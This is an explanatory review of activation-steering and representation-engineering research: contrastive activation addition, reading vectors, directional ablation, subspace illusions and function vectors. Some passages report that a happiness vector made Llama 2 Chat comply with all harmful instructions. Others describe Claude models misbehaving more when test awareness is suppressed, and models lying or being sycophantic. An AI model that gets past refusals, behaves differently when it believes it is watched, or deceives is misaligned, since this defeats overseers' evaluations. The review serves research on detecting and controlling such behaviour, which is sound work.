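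The final version does vary the system prompt, but it uses only one or two sentences for each direction. The results therefore show that CAA can add to a simple prompt, but not that it beats the best one. In a later project with a different method of training vectors, Turner and Kurzeja improved the truthfulness scores of Google's Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10%. On an updated version of the models, prompting worked much better and the vectors no longer beat it.

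### The comparison with finetuning

On multiple-choice questions, finetuning towards a behaviour raised the score more than adding the vector did in six of the seven cases. The exception was sycophancy, where the finetuned model got only 44% of the test questions right, worse than guessing, so the training had failed. Adding a vector to a finetuned model usually changed little, partly because many scores were already close to 0 or 1.

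In the first version of the paper, finetuning for sycophancy reached at least 95% accuracy on multiple-choice questions but had little effect on open-ended answers. Turner's post reports that Claude 2 rated 8% of the original model's responses as sycophantic, 12.5% after finetuning, 22% with the vector and 32.5% with both.

Turner's explanation is that finetuning only has to make the right letter likely, so once the model gives that letter a probability near 1, there is almost nothing left to learn from the question. CAA makes the model process both letters and subtracts the resulting activations, which can still produce a difference when the model already answers correctly. One commenter suggested that finetuning might work as well as CAA if it gave more weight to answers the model had given a low probability, since CAA weights all pairs equally, but the team did not test this.

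Turner also argues that finetuning and the vector must work differently, because otherwise finetuning would have used up most of the vector's benefit. This doesn't follow, because two pushes along the same direction can add up as long as the model's response has not levelled off. The vector raised the log-odds of a sycophantic response by about 1.2 in both the original model and the finetuned one. Either a shared direction or two independent mechanisms would produce this result.

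The experiment also does not show that the benefits combine for reducing sycophancy. Finetuning alone cut the rate to 2% and subtracting the vector cut it to 1%, so a combination had almost nothing left to improve. Turner acknowledged in the discussion that a harder set of questions would be needed.

### Effects on general knowledge

The team used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to test whether steering damaged the model's knowledge. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With a vector added or subtracted, that average was between 0.57 and 0.65. The largest loss came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which is the change a developer would want to make.

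These losses are small, but each answer on the test is a single letter, so the results are little guide to longer reasoning. Raj selected steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on MMLU and two similar tests within 3 percentage points. The same settings still lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on grade-school maths problems, which require several written steps. The maths test had only 64 questions, and most of the individual drops could be due to chance.

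### Does the vector track the behaviour?

Besides adding the sycophancy vector to see what it can cause, Rimsky and colleagues examined whether it measures what the unsteered model is doing. They computed the dot product between the vector and the activation at each token of a response. In one example, a user who loves astrology asked whether the stars dictate one's destiny. The dot products were negative where the model respectfully pointed out that the scientific consensus was against astrology, as they should be if the direction tracks sycophancy. The team says the values generally matched their intuitions about the text. This supports the claim that the same direction is active when the model behaves normally, but the check is informal. Comparing the dot products with blind ratings of many tokens would be more convincing.

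The team also tested vectors at layers other than the ones they came from. A sycophancy vector from layer 15 of the 7B model worked at nearby layers, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 15. This suggests that the sycophancy direction keeps its meaning over several layers.

Finally, the team compared the chat model with its base model, the version before Meta trained it to be a helpful and safe assistant. If both represent sycophancy along the same direction, chat training changed how the model uses the concept more than how it stores it. In the first version of the paper, the similarity between the two models' sycophancy vectors generally declined from layer to layer, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15, a range that includes the layers where steering works best. This suggests that some of the representation survived chat training, but when the team steered each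 model with the other's vector, only a little of the effect carried over, and they called its size insignificant.

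## Reading concepts from activations and controlling them

Rimsky and colleagues built their vectors for steering, then checked informally whether the vectors also tracked the model's behaviour. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite order, first looking for a direction that measures a concept, such as truthfulness, and then trying to control the model with it. They posted the paper in October 2023, two months after the ActAdd paper, and revised it in March 2025.

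Zou and colleagues call their approach "top-down". They start with a concept and look for a pattern of activations across a whole layer that varies with it. Mechanistic interpretability, the main alternative, starts with single neurons and the circuits that connect them. The top-down approach is quicker and works for concepts whose circuits nobody has found, but it doesn't explain how the model computes the concept or what else the same pattern represents.

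### Linear artificial tomography

The method for finding a direction is linear artificial tomography (LAT), named by analogy with brain scanning. It has three steps:

1. Choose texts that vary in the concept and put each into a template. For truthfulness, the template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
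2. Run the model on each text and record the activation at the last token, just before the model would state the amount.
3. Arrange the texts in pairs, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, normalise the differences, and compute their first principal component. This is the unit vector u for which the projections of the differences onto u have the largest variance.

The result is the reading vector, and projecting a new text's activation onto it gives that text's score. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

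The pairs can be random, so the more truthful text sometimes comes first and sometimes second. Averaging the differences would cancel out the truthfulness, but a principal component finds the axis whichever way each difference points. It doesn't show which end of the axis means "true". Zou and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised, but they use a few labelled examples to identify that end and choose the layer.

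A second kind of template captures what the researchers call functions, meaning things a model does, such as lying. They tell the model "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same with "a dishonest person", and follow both versions with the same statement. They cut the statement off after each token and take the difference between the two versions' activations at that point. They also reverse the sign of every second difference, because the calculation subtracts the average difference, which would otherwise remove most of the honesty component they all share.

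The axis of greatest variation may not match the intended concept. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of runs do much worse than average because the first component captures a superficial feature of the examples. The template helps prevent this. Accuracy fell sharply when they left it out of a test that asked which of two scenarios was more pleasant.

### Reading truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice form, each question has one correct answer among several, and guessing scores about 22%. Zou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer with Llama 2 Chat models. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The second method asks the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". LAT picks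 the answer with the highest projection onto a direction. They built this direction separately from each of three sets of examples: school science questions, questions and answers written by the 13B model, and the sample questions supplied with TruthfulQA.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| Verbal rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 47.2% |
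| LAT, science questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| LAT, TruthfulQA samples | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

The directions from all three sets of examples beat standard scoring by a wide margin, but their advantage over asking the model for a rating is less consistent. In the 13B model, the direction from science questions did no better than the verbal rating (49.6% against 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 runs), and the other two directions did only three or four points better. LAT's higher average comes mostly from the 7B model, where reading the direction beat asking by more than 20 points.

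The researchers also tested the base Llama 2 models on five standard question-answering benchmarks. They gave LAT the same number of examples as they included in an ordinary prompt. LAT's average accuracy was higher than the prompt's on all five benchmarks, by 1 to 11 points.

### Three controllers and three operations

Zou and colleagues control a model with one of three "controllers". The simplest is the reading vector itself, which is the same for every input.

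A contrast vector is different for each input. The model processes the input once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the vector is the difference between the two activations. Changing one layer's activations alters those in later layers, so the researchers recompute the vector at each layer they edit. This more than triples the computation needed to run the model.

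Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost to training. It adds small trainable matrices to the attention weights and adjusts them until the activations match a target:

target = h(x) + α·(h(x⁺) − h(x⁻))

Here h(x) is the original model's activation for an input, x⁺ and x⁻ are the same input with the truthful and untruthful instructions, and α sets the strength. The trained model should then behave like the original model with a contrast vector added to its activations. Since LoRRA changes the weights, it is a form of finetuning with a target taken from activations.

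Zou and colleagues add or subtract a vector v, project it out, or use it for amplification by sign, which pushes the activation h further towards whichever side it is already on:

h' = h + sign(h·v)·v

For honesty, the researchers measured standard TruthfulQA accuracy with each controller. Their version of ActAdd uses only the last token of each prompt.

| Model | No control | ActAdd variant | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
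|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

The fixed vectors helped a little, while contrast vectors added 17 and 18 points. Zou and colleagues say that directly prompting the model to be more truthful did not raise the standard score, though they give no figures. If so, the difference between two prompts' activations raised the score when the truthful prompt alone did not. One possible reason is that the subtraction removes the effects of having an instruction at all and pushes the model away from untruthfulness. The researchers also tuned the contrast vector's strength and layers on a small set of examples, and they don't describe a similar search for a good prompt.

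They tried amplification by sign on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Simply adding a vector that represents harmfulness would make every request seem more harmful, so they used the sign to push harmless requests the other way. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, refused only 16% of harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of near-nonsense that disables refusal. With amplification it refused 83%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98% to 92%. Plain addition did almost as well, with the model refusing 81% of the harmful requests and answering 92% of the harmless ones.

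Zou and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat 13B 500 harmful instructions. It complied with none by default, none when they added a sadness vector, and all when they added a happiness vector. The sadness result shows that not every emotion vector stops the model from refusing, although they did not test random vectors for comparison. They compare the happiness effect to people being more obliging in a good mood. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the model start with an enthusiastic offer of help, which is hard to continue as a refusal.

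### Four tests of a direction

Accurate reading shows only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues propose four tests of whether a direction represents a concept.

| Test | Procedure | Main concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Check whether the projection predicts the concept on new texts | Truthfulness, honesty, utility, emotion, harmfulness |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or weaken the direction and observe the output | Honesty, utility, emotion, harmfulness |
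| Termination | Remove the direction and measure the loss of performance | Utility |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, restore only the direction, and measure how much performance returns | None |

Utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it, is the best-tested concept. For correlation, LAT correctly identified the more pleasant of two scenarios 81% of the time. For manipulation, the researchers had the model complete 250 scenarios with the direction added and again with it subtracted, then used a sentiment classifier to check whether adding it produced more positive completions. For termination, they projected the direction out and repeated the accuracy test.

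Several methods of finding the direction ranked differently across the three tests. Logistic regression, which fits the direction that best separates labelled examples, had the highest accuracy, but its direction hardly changed the model's output. The difference between "Love" and "Hate", which is close to Turner and colleagues' vector, predicted utility and steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The first principal component and the difference in means did well in all three tests.

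These results confirm that a concept can be read from a direction that doesn't control it, and that a direction can control a concept without being necessary for it. But Zou and colleagues ran only the first two tests for most concepts, and later studies relied mainly on removing the direction. None of the four tests examines whether an ordinary prompt affects the model's behaviour through the direction.

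### Does the model know that it is wrong?

Zou and colleagues make the bold claim that most of the low TruthfulQA scores are due to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that contradict its own concept of truth. They call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it says what it believes. Their evidence is that the direction identifies correct answers that standard scoring misses.

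Standard scoring is weak evidence of what a model asserts, because it measures only how probable the text is, and a popular superstition can be more probable as text than its correction. The score is also a sum of log-probabilities, so each extra token lowers it, and true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer than false ones. Asking the 70B model to rate the answers raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2%, about three quarters of the way to the best LAT score, which suggests that it was not concealing much. The 7B model is a better candidate for hidden knowledge, because asking it barely helped, but a small model may be bad at using a seven-step scale.

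Another possibility is that the direction picks up the style of the answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner describes a decision tree that could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. It compares the options with one another, which LAT cannot do because it scores each answer separately. But single answers contain clues too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) studied a revised version of the benchmark with two options per question. A classifier using only six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

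A direction that happened to respond to negation would therefore score above chance. Negation probably doesn't explain most of LAT's success, since directions built from school science questions did nearly as well as those built from TruthfulQA's own samples, and science questions are unlikely to favour "no" in the same way.

The template is a more serious problem for the conclusion. It prompts the model to judge an answer, and LAT reads the activation just before the model would state its judgement. The model may form that judgement only because of the prompt. If so, the reading does not show that the model represented the answer as false when it gave the answer a high probability without being prompted to judge it.

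There is evidence that asking a model whether a statement is correct changes how it represents truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to detect true statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They presented statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" either alone or after a question about whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the truth directions found with and without the question were almost at right angles. Truth directions also generalised better with the question. For example, probes trained on two-step arithmetic worked poorly on facts about cities without the question and almost perfectly with it.

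The angle alone may exaggerate the difference. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. A version that gives more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot explained 98%. However, when Poulis and colleagues applied probes from the unasked condition directly to the asked condition, accuracy dropped sharply at some layers.

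An experiment by Zou and colleagues helps to separate the model's judgement of an answer from the reply it is about to give. They added a remark in which the user randomly guesses that the answer's truthfulness is low or high. With the 7B model, LAT's accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, a larger proportional drop than for the verbal rating. A few tokens earlier, in the middle of the word "truthfulness", accuracy hardly changed (52.4% to 51.8%). The last token seems to reflect what the model is about to say, while the earlier one seems to contain a more stable assessment. This is better evidence for an internal judgement of truth than the main TruthfulQA result, although the template still prompts the model to make that judgement.

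### One truth direction or several?

Saying that a model contradicts its concept of truth also assumes that it has only one. Zou and colleagues infer this because their three sets of examples gave similar scores, but all three consist of short factual questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether all models have a truth direction, but reports that truthfulness probes generalise well. The two 2026 studies find clearer limits.

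Both measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe always scores the false statement higher. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements at layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on the same kind of statement with "not" in it. Probes at those layers tracked a mixture of truth and grammatical form, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. Harder tasks remained difficult at every layer. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

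Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe worked well on the other four types of truth, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them. The researchers conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of example finds a mixture of both.

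The general direction controlled the model poorly. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.05 and 0.93. The general direction may have done worse partly because its training data included sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions.

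### Honesty as a response to instructions

Zou and colleagues extracted the honesty direction from true statements only. The two conditions differed only in whether the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest, so the vector measures what that instruction does to the activations. It told the two conditions apart with over 90% accuracy on new examples, but this shows only that it can detect the instruction.

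Ying and colleagues reused the "dishonest person" instruction to test for this kind of confusion. A true statement goes against that instruction, so they counted true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on this test, and one that tracked compliance with the user's expectations would score near 1. Their probes scored about 0.55, so the probes tracked neither reliably.

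Zou and colleagues' honesty vector works outside the setting it came from. They summed its scores over 20 layers to make a lie detector, which responded when a model with an incentive to lie did so without being told to. Adding the vector made the model answer honestly in every case they tried, including one where the prompt told it to lie, and subtracting it produced lies. These demonstrations suggest that an instruction to be dishonest and spontaneous lying share a direction, but they are a handful of selected examples. The detector also responded to a passage in which the model answered honestly but mentioned the option of lying ("say that I did better"), so it may partly track the topic of dishonesty.

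A better way to establish dishonesty is to compare what a model says in different situations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Representation Engineering*, first puts a factual question to a model several times in neutral terms. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, then give it a reason to say something else. GPT-4o contradicted its belief in 44.5% of 1,500 such cases. Models can therefore be shown to be dishonest in this sense without using a direction. Ren and colleagues also say that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure whether a model's beliefs are accurate, which undercuts the earlier use of TruthfulQA as a test of honesty.

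They used this benchmark to compare LoRRA with a system prompt that told the model to be honest and truthful. In Llama 2 7B, the prompt reduced lying by 12.2 percentage points and LoRRA reduced it by 6.6. In the 13B model, the prompt reduced it by 8.8 points and LoRRA by 13.1, so neither method was consistently better. These reductions may include cases where the model became evasive rather than honest, since the benchmark doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie.

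## Removing a direction to test whether the model uses it

Adding a vector shows how later layers respond when an activation moves in a certain direction, but not whether activations ever move that way on their own. Suppose every ordinary text gives the same projection onto some direction, but later layers would respond strongly if that projection changed. A steering vector along that direction would greatly change the output, even though the direction had never affected anything the model wrote.

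Researchers therefore also run the opposite experiment, directional ablation. They remove the activations' component along the direction and check whether the behaviour stops, as in Zou and colleagues' termination test. Adding and removing directions may give different results. In *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, a small study posted on LessWrong in 2026, adding either of two vectors changed how often a model cheated, but suppressing either of two other directions did not reduce cheating. This is only weak evidence, because the vectors differed between the two tests and each condition had only 30 to 50 runs.

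### Zero or the average

Projecting out a unit vector u, with h' = h − (u·h)u, sets the projection to zero for every text, so the model can no longer tell texts apart along u. But zero may be an abnormal value. Suppose the projection onto a sentiment direction averages 12 on positive reviews and 8 on negative ones. Setting it to zero would make every review look far more negative than a typical negative review, and the model might fail for that reason alone. The affine correction puts back a normal amount:

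h' = h − (u·h)u + (u·m)u

Here m is a reference activation. If m is the average over all the reviews, for example, every review would have a projection of 10. Both formulas erase the same information, but the second keeps the activation within its usual range.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, build on earlier work in which adding or removing a single direction affected refusal. They take m from texts without the behaviour, so that the edited model should act as if the behaviour were absent. They found that plain ablation made one recurrent model write strings of digits and symbols, while the version using m left its text coherent. A behaviour that disappears under plain ablation may therefore have disappeared only because the model broke down.

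### Removing sentiment

The best-known ablation of a sentiment direction is by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They looked for the direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, using template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". Five methods, including the difference in means, gave similar directions in GPT-2's first layer, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

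For the ablation, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction that changes the model's prediction most when its value is swapped between a positive and a negative text. They tested this direction on sentences from real film reviews, each followed by "Review Sentiment:". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The last column of the table shows how far the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one fell after the ablation.

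| Intervention | Accuracy | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions removed at every token | over 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction removed at every token and layer | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole activation at commas replaced by the average comma | 81% | 17% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. The test used only reviews the model had got right, so any disturbance could only lower the score, but removing random directions under the same conditions barely lowered it.

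A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model evidently stores the sentiment of the preceding words there and uses it later. Removing one direction from the activations at the commas hurt performance about as much as replacing those activations entirely, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along that direction.

The model still kept 29% of its log-odds. It may have other representations of sentiment, or later components may partly compensate for the loss (self-repair). The result also depends on how Tigges and colleagues found the direction. In the smaller Pythia-1.4b, swapping the DAS direction between reviews flipped 53.5% of the answers, compared with 17.4% for the difference in means and 0.6% for a random direction. DAS searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output, which may not be the one the model normally uses.

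Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, returned to sentiment with Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They generated positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences, then subtracted the activations of each matched pair. On new events, the average difference closely matched the direction they had found earlier (cosine similarity 0.953 to 0.975). In individual pairs, however, removing that direction left 83–91% of the difference's length. Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one pair. Even so, the direction accounts for 17–30% of the squared length in individual pairs, a large share for one direction among thousands.

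After Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from recorded activations, what remained was partly related to tone. When they steered Llama with what remained, judges found the steered text a better match for the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs. But they did not remove the shared direction from a model while it performed a task, so they did not test whether newer models need that direction to recognise sentiment.

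### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an intervention can work through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden numbers:

hidden activation = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

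The direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected number with the dormant one. Activation patching replaces part of the activation for one input with the same part from another. If the network is processing x = 1 and an experimenter patches in the component along u from x = 5, the difference in the first number between the two inputs also changes the second number, and the output changes as if u carried the signal.

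| Intervention while x = 1 | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number patched from x = 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction u patched from x = 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First two numbers patched from x = 5 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number set to zero | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction u projected out | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| First two numbers set to zero | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

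The same arithmetic makes an ablation study misleading. Projecting out u destroys the output as completely as removing the third number does, because it pushes the dormant number to a value it never normally takes. The projection onto u also tracks x perfectly, and adding u raises the output, so u passes all three tests even though the network never uses it. Removing more reveals the error, because the output is correct again when the first two numbers are both set to zero.

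Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and should predict "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had traced how certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among that MLP's hidden numbers and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

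| What they patched | Fall in log-odds of the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. MLPs are especially prone to this illusion because they compress their hidden activations, from 3,072 numbers to 768 in this model, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion, and their direction there kept most of its effect after they removed the part that could not affect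 later computation. Most steering vectors act on the residual stream, as did Tigges and colleagues' ablation, so the illusion is less likely to explain their results, though it still could.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and that a direction that includes some of this variation can still be a good description of what the network does.

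They use the toy network to criticise the test for illusions, which deletes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the rest still works. The output does not change if the third number rises by 2 while the second falls by 1, so even the third number's own axis has a disconnected part. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect. The direction that carries the signal therefore fails the test. By the same calculation, the misleading direction u keeps 40% of the full effect. Rescaling what is left of each direction to length one restores the full effect of both, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would make u the direction that carries the signal.

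The dispute over GPT-2 is partly about measurement. Wu and colleagues regard a flip rate of about 4% as a failure to find anything, and warn that log-odds can exaggerate small changes. For example, if the probability a model gives its answer falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log-odds halve but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 started with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in log-odds would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1.

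The reply also doesn't explain why one direction matters when the whole MLP activation does not. Makelov and colleagues allow that the MLP might contain two real pathways that normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Patching or ablating the whole component as well is an easy way to check any result for a single direction.

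### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Suppressing directions can help AI companies check whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test, which would make its score a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes an experiment with four vectors related to this recognition. One came from the difference between "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and a sentence in which the assistant is just having a conversation.

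The researchers subtracted each vector at all layers, at a strength of about a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. Stronger steering began to produce garbled or odd output. Subtraction differs from strict ablation because it shifts every activation by the same amount and may push the model past neutral, towards treating the situation as real. The controls were vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

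In automated audits, where another model probes Claude in many scenarios, subtracting the testing-versus-conversation vector made Claude say less often that it was being tested and misbehave moderately more. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase was largest for cooperating with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero even when Claude mentioned testing much less often.

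The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. But other vectors about assistants and users might also have made the model more compliant, which a control vector about trains cannot rule out. To explain the increase, Anthropic suggests that Claude may be more likely to assist misuse in real conversations than in tests, or that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check this in real conversations.

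Steering also only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. In the blackmail test, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and used a tool that translates activations into words to look for signs of this recognition. Steering nearly eliminated explicit remarks about testing. It also substantially reduced the internal signs, but they remained fairly common. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

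In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by training a model to write Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, mainly when it was being evaluated. They then steered the trained model with a vector made from the model as it was before this training, and it behaved during evaluation as it would in deployment. This shows that suppression can work when a behaviour is known to depend on recognising a test, although a habit that researchers trained deliberately may be easier to switch off than one that developed on its own.

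Results from other models are mixed. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on LessWrong, reports that subtracting a test-awareness vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effects of such steering differed between open models, and that Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when steered away from test awareness.

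A model that recognises a test does not always behave well either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes translating the model's activations into words for transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some of these transcripts, the model complied even though the translations suggested it believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse.

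## Tracing how examples in a prompt become a task vector

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a direction and then tested what it did. Studies of in-context examples start from an ordinary prompt and look for where the model stores the task. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually answer "dirty", although the prompt never mentions antonyms. Information about the task must therefore travel from the examples to the final arrow, where the model predicts the answer.

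In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced how examples in a prompt become a task vector. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular component. They found that a few attention heads carry most of the information about the task, and that the sum of these heads' outputs, which they call a function vector, can make the model do the task without any examples.

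### Ranking the attention heads

They first tried a simpler method, averaging the last token's activation over many antonym prompts and adding the average to prompts that contained a single word and no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for a more effective vector.

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, keep the prompts it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
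2. Shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer follow a rule, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". Record the probability of "dirty".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "dirty".
4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
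5. Add up the top heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
6. Add the vector to the last token's activation at one layer of a new prompt.

The ranking averages over tasks, so the same heads supply the vectors for antonyms and for capital cities. In GPT-J, these heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the final token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small".

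The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms. It covers only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so the scores show how much of the ten-example performance the vector restores.

| Model | Heads summed | Layer | Shuffled examples, without → with vector | No examples, without → with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 of 448 | 9 of 28 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
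| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 of 2,816 | 15 of 44 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 26 of 80 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

Choosing the heads made a large difference. In GPT-J, the function vector reached 57.5% accuracy without examples, compared with 9.5% for the plain average activation. Both did much better with shuffled examples, which still show the format and the kind of word to expect, so the function vector evidently doesn't supply everything that examples do.

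This is better evidence about prompts than ActAdd provides, because the patched outputs come from working prompts and go back into the same heads. It shows that these outputs are enough to restore much of the task performance. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the activations of these heads, which is evidence that the model also needs them.

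### What the vector does to later layers

The function vector works best when added about a third of the way through the model, and its effect drops sharply in late layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computation in the layers that follow, rather than just making certain answers more likely.

Adding a fixed vector cannot turn each word in a pair of antonyms into the other. If adding v to the vector for "hot" gave "cold", and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then adding v twice would lead back to the start, so v would have to be zero. A single vector can only specify the task of finding an opposite, and later layers have to find it.

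The team also converted the antonym vector into scores for words. The top five were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are not the answers to particular queries. When they fitted a new vector to reproduce the scores of the top 100 words, it gave the right antonym only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original vector. The original vector must therefore contain information that those scores don't capture.

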